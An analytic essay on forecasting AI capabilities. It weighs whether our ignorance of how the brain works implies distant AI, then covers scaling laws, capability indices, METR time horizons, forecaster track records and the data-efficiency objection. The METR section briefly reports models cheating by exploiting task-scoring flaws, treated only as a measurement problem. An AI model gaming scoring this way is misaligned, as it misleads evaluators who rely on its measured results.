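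His point about motives is speculative, as he acknowledges with "perhaps". His points about the pressures on animals are stronger, because engineers mostly don't face those pressures. The cases in the table also support him, since flapping flight, nitrogenase and protein folding all stayed puzzling after people had found another way to get the result they wanted. The heart is an exception. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that it pumps blood around the body, centuries before anyone built an artificial one. This is only a mild objection, because the brain is so much more complicated than the heart.

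Kokotajlo's argument gives no reason to think that powerful AI is close. It removes a reason for thinking that it is far away.

### How much the puzzle should move a forecast

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Call human-level AI "near" if engineers could build it within, say, ten years, and "far" if they could not. Then

P(near | puzzle) = P(puzzle | near) × P(near) / [P(puzzle | near) × P(near) + P(puzzle | far) × P(far)]

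where "puzzle" means that nobody can explain how the brain produces intelligence, and P(puzzle | near) is the probability of that if human-level AI is near. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that AI is near. If the brain would be a puzzle with probability 0.99 when AI is far and 0.95 when it is near, then observing the puzzle lowers the probability that AI is near to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49 per cent, a change of one percentage point. If the second figure is 0.5, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or about 34 per cent, which is a substantial change. Someone who began at 80 per cent would end at 79 with the first pair of figures and at 67 with the second.

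So everything depends on how likely the puzzle would be if AI were near. Let *q* be the chance that, if human-level AI is near, it is near because someone has explained the brain. In that case there is no puzzle left. Otherwise, suppose that the puzzle is as likely as it is when AI is far. Then

P(puzzle | near) = 0.99 × (1 − *q*)

A value of 0.95 corresponds to a *q* of about 4 per cent, and a value of 0.5 to a *q* of about 50 per cent. Anyone who uses 0.5 is in effect assuming that about half of the ways AI could be near involve explaining the brain. This assumption is a weaker version of the hidden premise, so it needs its own support.

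A historical record could supply that support if about half of the successful replacements for natural systems had come after someone explained the original. For example, the researchers who got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978 needed to know its amino acid sequence and the genetic code. A defender could also argue that progress in AI and neuroscience tends to go together, since a good theory of learning would help both. In that case, our failure to understand the brain would suggest that AI was far away, even if engineers never used an explanation of the brain. But the most capable AI systems today came from training, not from an explanation of the brain, which counts heavily against a figure as low as 0.5.

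Some critics list many puzzles, such as memory, sleep and how children learn from so few examples. These aren't independent pieces of evidence, because someone who already expects natural selection to produce puzzling brains will not be much surprised by the tenth puzzle. Kokotajlo is therefore right to give such lists very little weight. If each puzzle were independent evidence with the probabilities 0.95 and 0.99, ten of them would lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

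### A test for sound objections

Kokotajlo accepts that some objections based on the brain could hold. If brains have a property that machines lack, he says, a critic must argue both that powerful AI probably needs the property and that engineers will not find it fairly soon after they have enough of the key resources, which he takes to be network size and amount of training. Engineers might find it through automated search, by using even more of those resources to make the problem easier, or through ingenuity and hints from biology.

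A missing explanation blocks an engineering project when the project needs what is missing and there is no quick way to supply it. Critics of the flying machine could have pointed out that birds use little energy and keep their balance in gusts. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency. They did need control, but the Wrights achieved it within a few years. In 1800, doubts that doctors would soon vaccinate against cholera or measles would have met both requirements, because doctors needed a general method and had none until Pasteur's. Doubts about emulating the worm meet both today, because emulation requires knowing how the neurons respond and there is no quick way to find out. Landgrebe and Smith's argument fails the first requirement, because they never show that an intelligent machine must emulate a brain.

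These verdicts are easy to reach in hindsight. Kokotajlo admits that someone in 1895 could have argued plausibly that flying machines needed both a bird's efficiency and its control, and that both were a long way off. A critic can use the test to work out what to argue, but still has to forecast how quickly engineers will solve an unsolved problem. Kokotajlo suggests that one objection that might pass the test is that machines need far more examples than people do to learn a task.

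### The attempts nobody remembers

A list of cases compiled from memory will make success look more common than it was, because successes leave products, companies and museums, while abandoned attempts often leave nothing. Few people who have heard of the aeroplane could name an inventor who spent twenty years on a machine with flapping wings and then gave up. The nine cases in the table are open to this criticism. They are also mostly cases in which the explanation was missing, so they cannot show how often an explanation came first, which we would need to know to estimate *q*.

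For the same reason, the four conditions above are hypotheses. They fit nine cases whose outcomes were already known, and a different set of cases might have suggested other conditions.

Flight may also be unusually easy to achieve. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately, but only one living species has language and science. This is some reason to think that intelligence is harder to reach, at least by natural selection. But something rare in nature, such as the wheel, may still be easy to engineer.

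When engineers fail to match something that nobody can explain, the obstacle may be materials, money or measurements rather than the missing explanation. Physicists have known since the late 1930s how nuclear fusion powers the sun, but no fusion power station yet supplies electricity to the public. If physicists had not known this, people would probably blame the delay on the missing explanation.

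A systematic survey would help show when a missing explanation blocks engineering. Researchers would choose a set of natural functions without looking at how attempts to engineer them turned out, record which mechanisms scientists had explained by some past date, and count how many of the explained and unexplained functions engineers had matched a few decades later. No such survey seems to have been published. Kokotajlo asked for a fuller study of attempts to build things with an obvious counterpart in biology, and thought that if flight proved typical, it would be strong evidence that powerful AI was near.

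*Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (AI Impacts, 2019) announced a project to compare engineers' solutions with nature's. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, listed 32 candidate problems, from flying and jumping to pumping blood and storing energy. For each one, it planned to find out how long engineers took to get from half of nature's best performance to equalling and then doubling it, how efficient the first equally good machines were, and how closely their designs resembled nature's. The group's *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* still describes the project as in progress and without results. Its published figures mostly concern the energy used in flight. For each joule of energy, the Wrights' first aeroplane carried between 0.02 and 0.06 kilograms one metre, and their later Model B carried about twice as much.

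Even a finished version would leave the main question open. It would compare the best machines with the best organisms, so it would omit attempts that produced no machine, and it would not cover what engineers understood at the time. Existing rough comparisons of artificial organs, solar panels and motors with their natural counterparts also cover only devices that work. The figure of 0.95 is therefore a judgement. The historical record can't rule out 0.8, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 45 per cent.

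## What this shows about predicting AI capability growth

If our ignorance of how the brain works moves a 50% forecast by only one to five percentage points, most of the forecast has to come from other evidence. We can reject the argument that engineers must explain an ability before they can build it, and still not know when they will match a particular ability or whether they ever will.

Machines now play chess, translate and prove theorems, all of which somebody once thought beyond them, and some people wrongly conclude that machines will soon do everything else. A list of past surprises leaves out the abilities that machines still lack. Optimists have been wrong too. Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. A surprising success at proving theorems is much better evidence about similar work, where a computer can check each answer and a model can practise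 all day, than about looking after a child.

Forecasters have no theory of intelligence to calculate from, so they take measurements and work from those, as the Wright brothers did without a theory of lift.

### Scaling laws

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the loss, the score for how badly a model predicts text, followed a simple formula:

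*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is now the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. *E* is the loss that no model can get below, because nobody can always guess the next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. People call such a regularity a scaling law.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the numbers. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original formula fitted these badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because the paper had rounded its numbers. Their corrected version is

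*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built using their results, had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97, which corresponds to a typical probability of 13.9 per cent for the correct next token. A model with ten times the parameters and text would need roughly a hundred times the compute. Its loss would be 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032, or about 1.89, which corresponds to 15.2 per cent. At the floor of 1.817, the probability would be about 16 per cent.

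Developers can use the formula to decide how to spend a budget before they train anything. The original fit implied about 70 tokens of text for each parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann's team used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that this advice holds up when the analysis is varied. The floor is less certain. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82, and the difference matters most for models far larger than any in the data. Hoffmann's team also reported margins of error so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

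Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which abilities a model will have, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from one in a thousand to near certainty. The model has gained a useful skill, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.000007, a drop that slightly better predictions of commas could also produce.

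Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of a job with twenty steps. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the job only 36 per cent of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent would raise its completion rate to 82 per cent. And the formula covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from later training on problems with checkable answers.

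### An index of tests and an index of paid work

Other forecasters therefore track abilities directly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, choosing the values so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *d*)))

comes as close as possible to the real scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The method makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests, and to keep the index going after the older tests become too easy.

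In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched the new record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

It is harder to say how much better a model gets when it gains five points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, whereas no measure of AI capability has a unit with a constant meaning. Stretching the top of the index and squeezing the bottom would keep the models in the same order but could turn a steady rise into an accelerating one. The index is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that their improvement is speeding up.

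The Remote Labor Index has a more concrete unit, the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as the professional a client had paid. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. But the index only includes projects that a freelancer can complete from a written brief and send back as files, which leaves out most jobs that depend on knowing colleagues or being physically present. The score also cannot keep rising at this pace for long, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

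### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and see which tasks a model can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The model usually works much faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would need less time.

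METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)ᵇ

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Metavert lists a 50 per cent horizon of 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 3.1 hours. Those two figures imply a *b* of about 0.8. If the curve held that far, the model would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of three or four minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

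From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days, according to Metavert. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is close to what one would have predicted from the earlier trend.

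The measurements have become less reliable as the models have improved. In the older set, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at over eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Models also cheat, such as by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

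The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for them than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose through much of this easier range during 2024, which may explain part of the faster growth since 2023. This cannot explain all of the faster growth, because horizons more than tripled between November 2025 and April 2026, when they were already far beyond 30 minutes.

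Figures from ordinary work are much lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Some of the difference may not reflect a weakness in the models, since employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. But METR's tasks also differ from most work in having clear instructions and automatic scoring.

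Results on METR's own new tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's trend is therefore good evidence about well-specified software tasks, but much weaker evidence about work where a large part of the difficulty is deciding what to do.

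### Trends without a known cause

People who know why a trend exists also know roughly what would end it. Nobody knows why the time-horizon trend exists, so between 2019 and 2025 a forecaster could fit the seven-month doubling very well and still have no way of knowing that it was about to change.

The likely cause of the change also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Developers began devoting much more compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A company that uses 1 per cent of its compute for this can increase the amount fiftyfold by moving compute from other uses. Once the share reaches half, the amount can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that the faster pace in its title will last only until 2026 or 2027, when a slower one will return.

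The trend could also steepen if AI speeds up AI research. METR examined this from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

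That extrapolation is much less certain than the evidence that AI is helping. The estimate relies partly on the Epoch index, so Lewis's objection to measuring speed on such a scale applies to it. Anthropic also said that the evidence METR had found most informative could help competitors, and removed most of it, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Faster programming may also leave researchers waiting for something else, such as the results of large training runs.

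The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the time horizon starts at 17.4 hours in April 2026 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 190 hours after two years, roughly a month of full-time work. If it doubles every 129 days, it reaches about 880 hours, or more than five months of work. Both rates come from METR's measurements over different periods.

### How well forecasters have done

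Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and could then revise their answers. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

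In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four forecasts, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

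Those results count against the forecasters, but less than four separate mistakes would, because all four answers were affected by language models improving faster than expected. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So the tournament does not support a general rule that technology arrives sooner than people expect.

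By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Individual forecasters did no better on these than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Combining forecasts helped a great deal, but the combined forecasts still did not clearly beat the trend. This supports extrapolation over about three years, especially since many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. It provides little evidence about extrapolation over thirty years. Forecasters who did well on the short-term questions did not share any particular view of the long-term risks.

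Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert on a later panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance was the same each year over those fifteen years, it was about 6 per cent a year. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis about a year after the report. Here too, the experts had thought success more likely than not, but had not expected it so soon.

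The same panel still gives distant dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which panelists gave a median 80 per cent chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent.

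Part of the reason is the definition, which requires the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation could delay AGI in this sense for decades after AI had transformed most of the others. The panelists also answered before the year's most striking mathematical results.

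Their shorter forecasts suggest that they were also too cautious. The median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If it doubled every 129 days from Mythos Preview, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50 per cent horizon of a working week would correspond to between four and ten hours at 80 per cent, if the ratio between the two horizons has stayed in its usual range. This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates for AGI earlier, but it does not establish how much earlier, because forecasters who misjudge software tasks may still be right about the slowest occupation.

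### The objection that people need less data

People learn from far less data than models do. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. The most capable models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed many lifetimes of it.

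Under Kokotajlo's two-part test, an objection based on a property of the brain holds only if powerful AI needs that property and engineers will be slow to supply it. The bad version of the data objection, which he considers first, fails the first part. In this version, powerful AI must be far away because learning from little data is important to people, and a person who learned as slowly as a model would be severely disabled. A similar objection about birds' low energy use would have failed for aeroplanes. A person who had to read every public computer program before writing one would never be worth training, but, as Patel points out, a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Models that learned from trillions of tokens have proved theorems that no person had managed to prove.

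The good version concerns work for which there is little data. Kokotajlo's examples include managing a company and leading an army. An AI that learned such work slowly would make serious mistakes, and by the time it had enough experience the world might have changed. Two further premises are that larger models will not solve the problem, because data efficiency improves too slowly with size, and that researchers have already spent decades looking for a better method. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but was not convinced, partly because he had not checked its claims.

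The scaling law allows a rough check of the claim about larger models. Suppose a developer has divided compute between parameters and data in the most efficient way, and then adds unlimited parameters. The parameter term falls to zero, so the data term can grow until the loss is back where it started. The amount of data needed falls by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

which is about 7 with the corrected values. Patel puts it at about 10. Either saving is tiny compared with a gap of 50,000. But the calculation extends the formula to models unlike any that Hoffmann's team trained, and it assumes that the training method stays the same. It shows that size alone is unlikely to close the gap, but a better method still might.

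Samuel Knoche argued in a June 2026 post on LessWrong that much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A learner driver has already spent sixteen years watching things move, while a new network starts with no experience. He cites a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, monsters, keys and other objects in a simple computer game. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the disguised version. They learned the original faster because they already knew what such objects usually do.

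Patel answers that evolution cannot have supplied most of the knowledge stored in a trained network, because the human genome is far too small to hold a large model's parameters. He adds that this knowledge cannot all come from years of seeing and hearing, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. These are good objections to any explanation that relies on stored knowledge or the quantity of sensation. But evolution may still have supplied something more compact, such as a good way of learning, and Patel himself thinks this likely.

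Some programs already learn quickly in small worlds. EfficientZero V2, for example, builds an internal model of a video game and plans inside it, so it can practise without playing. After about two hours of play per game, its average score on 26 Atari games was more than twice that of a human player. But it beat the human on only 15 of the 26, and in one game that requires long exploration it scored 100 against the human's 70,000. Knoche expects such methods to reduce the need for data in other areas too, usually in exchange for more compute.

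Byrnes replied that even a fair comparison leaves a gap, because no existing general-purpose program could learn to drive in thirty hours after the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos. He argued that if one could, someone would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what the makers of self-driving cars did. Knoche agreed that a few ideas are missing, but gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some further known techniques and about two years of varied driving, could drive as well as a person. Nobody has tried this, so the disagreement is unresolved.

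The objection therefore fails for mathematics and programming, where models can generate their own practice and check the results. It is much stronger for household robots. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks. The hardware cannot be the whole problem, since a person can do useful work with the same arm. For robots, the objection passes the first part of the test for now. Whether it passes the second depends on how soon someone finds a method that learns from less data. AI companies hope that AI systems that do research will help them find one.

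### What to ask about an ability nobody understands

Nobody understands how scientists choose good research questions, but this alone is little reason to think that machines won't be able to do it for a long time. Machines can already find some proofs, even though nobody can explain how mathematicians find them.

Forecasters would find it more useful to ask how anyone would recognise success, and how soon. A computer can check a formal proof as soon as it is finished, but scientists may need years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Developers therefore have few clear results they can use to train a model to choose research questions. This reason for doubt would remain even if neuroscientists could explain scientific judgement. Forecasters should then ask whether there is a quicker substitute, such as the opinions of experienced researchers or the results of small experiments,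 and whether models that do well on it also choose better questions.

The next step is to find out what existing models can do on the task itself, or on the nearest task anyone has measured. In November 2026, METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which is more informative here than a week-long time horizon in software. But a single result can't show how quickly models are improving, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months. A forecaster would therefore want METR's exercise repeated with newer models.

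It also matters whether an imperfect version would be useful. A laboratory might benefit from a model that proposes a hundred research questions, only three of them good, as long as its scientists can easily pick those out. A laboratory with no scientists to do this would need a far more reliable model.

Finally, the forecaster can ask for a date, a probability and a result that would settle the matter. "Not for a long time" could mean three years or fifty. Somebody could score a forecast that gives a probability that METR's researchers will still find fewer than one in ten AI-designed tests useful at the end of 2028.
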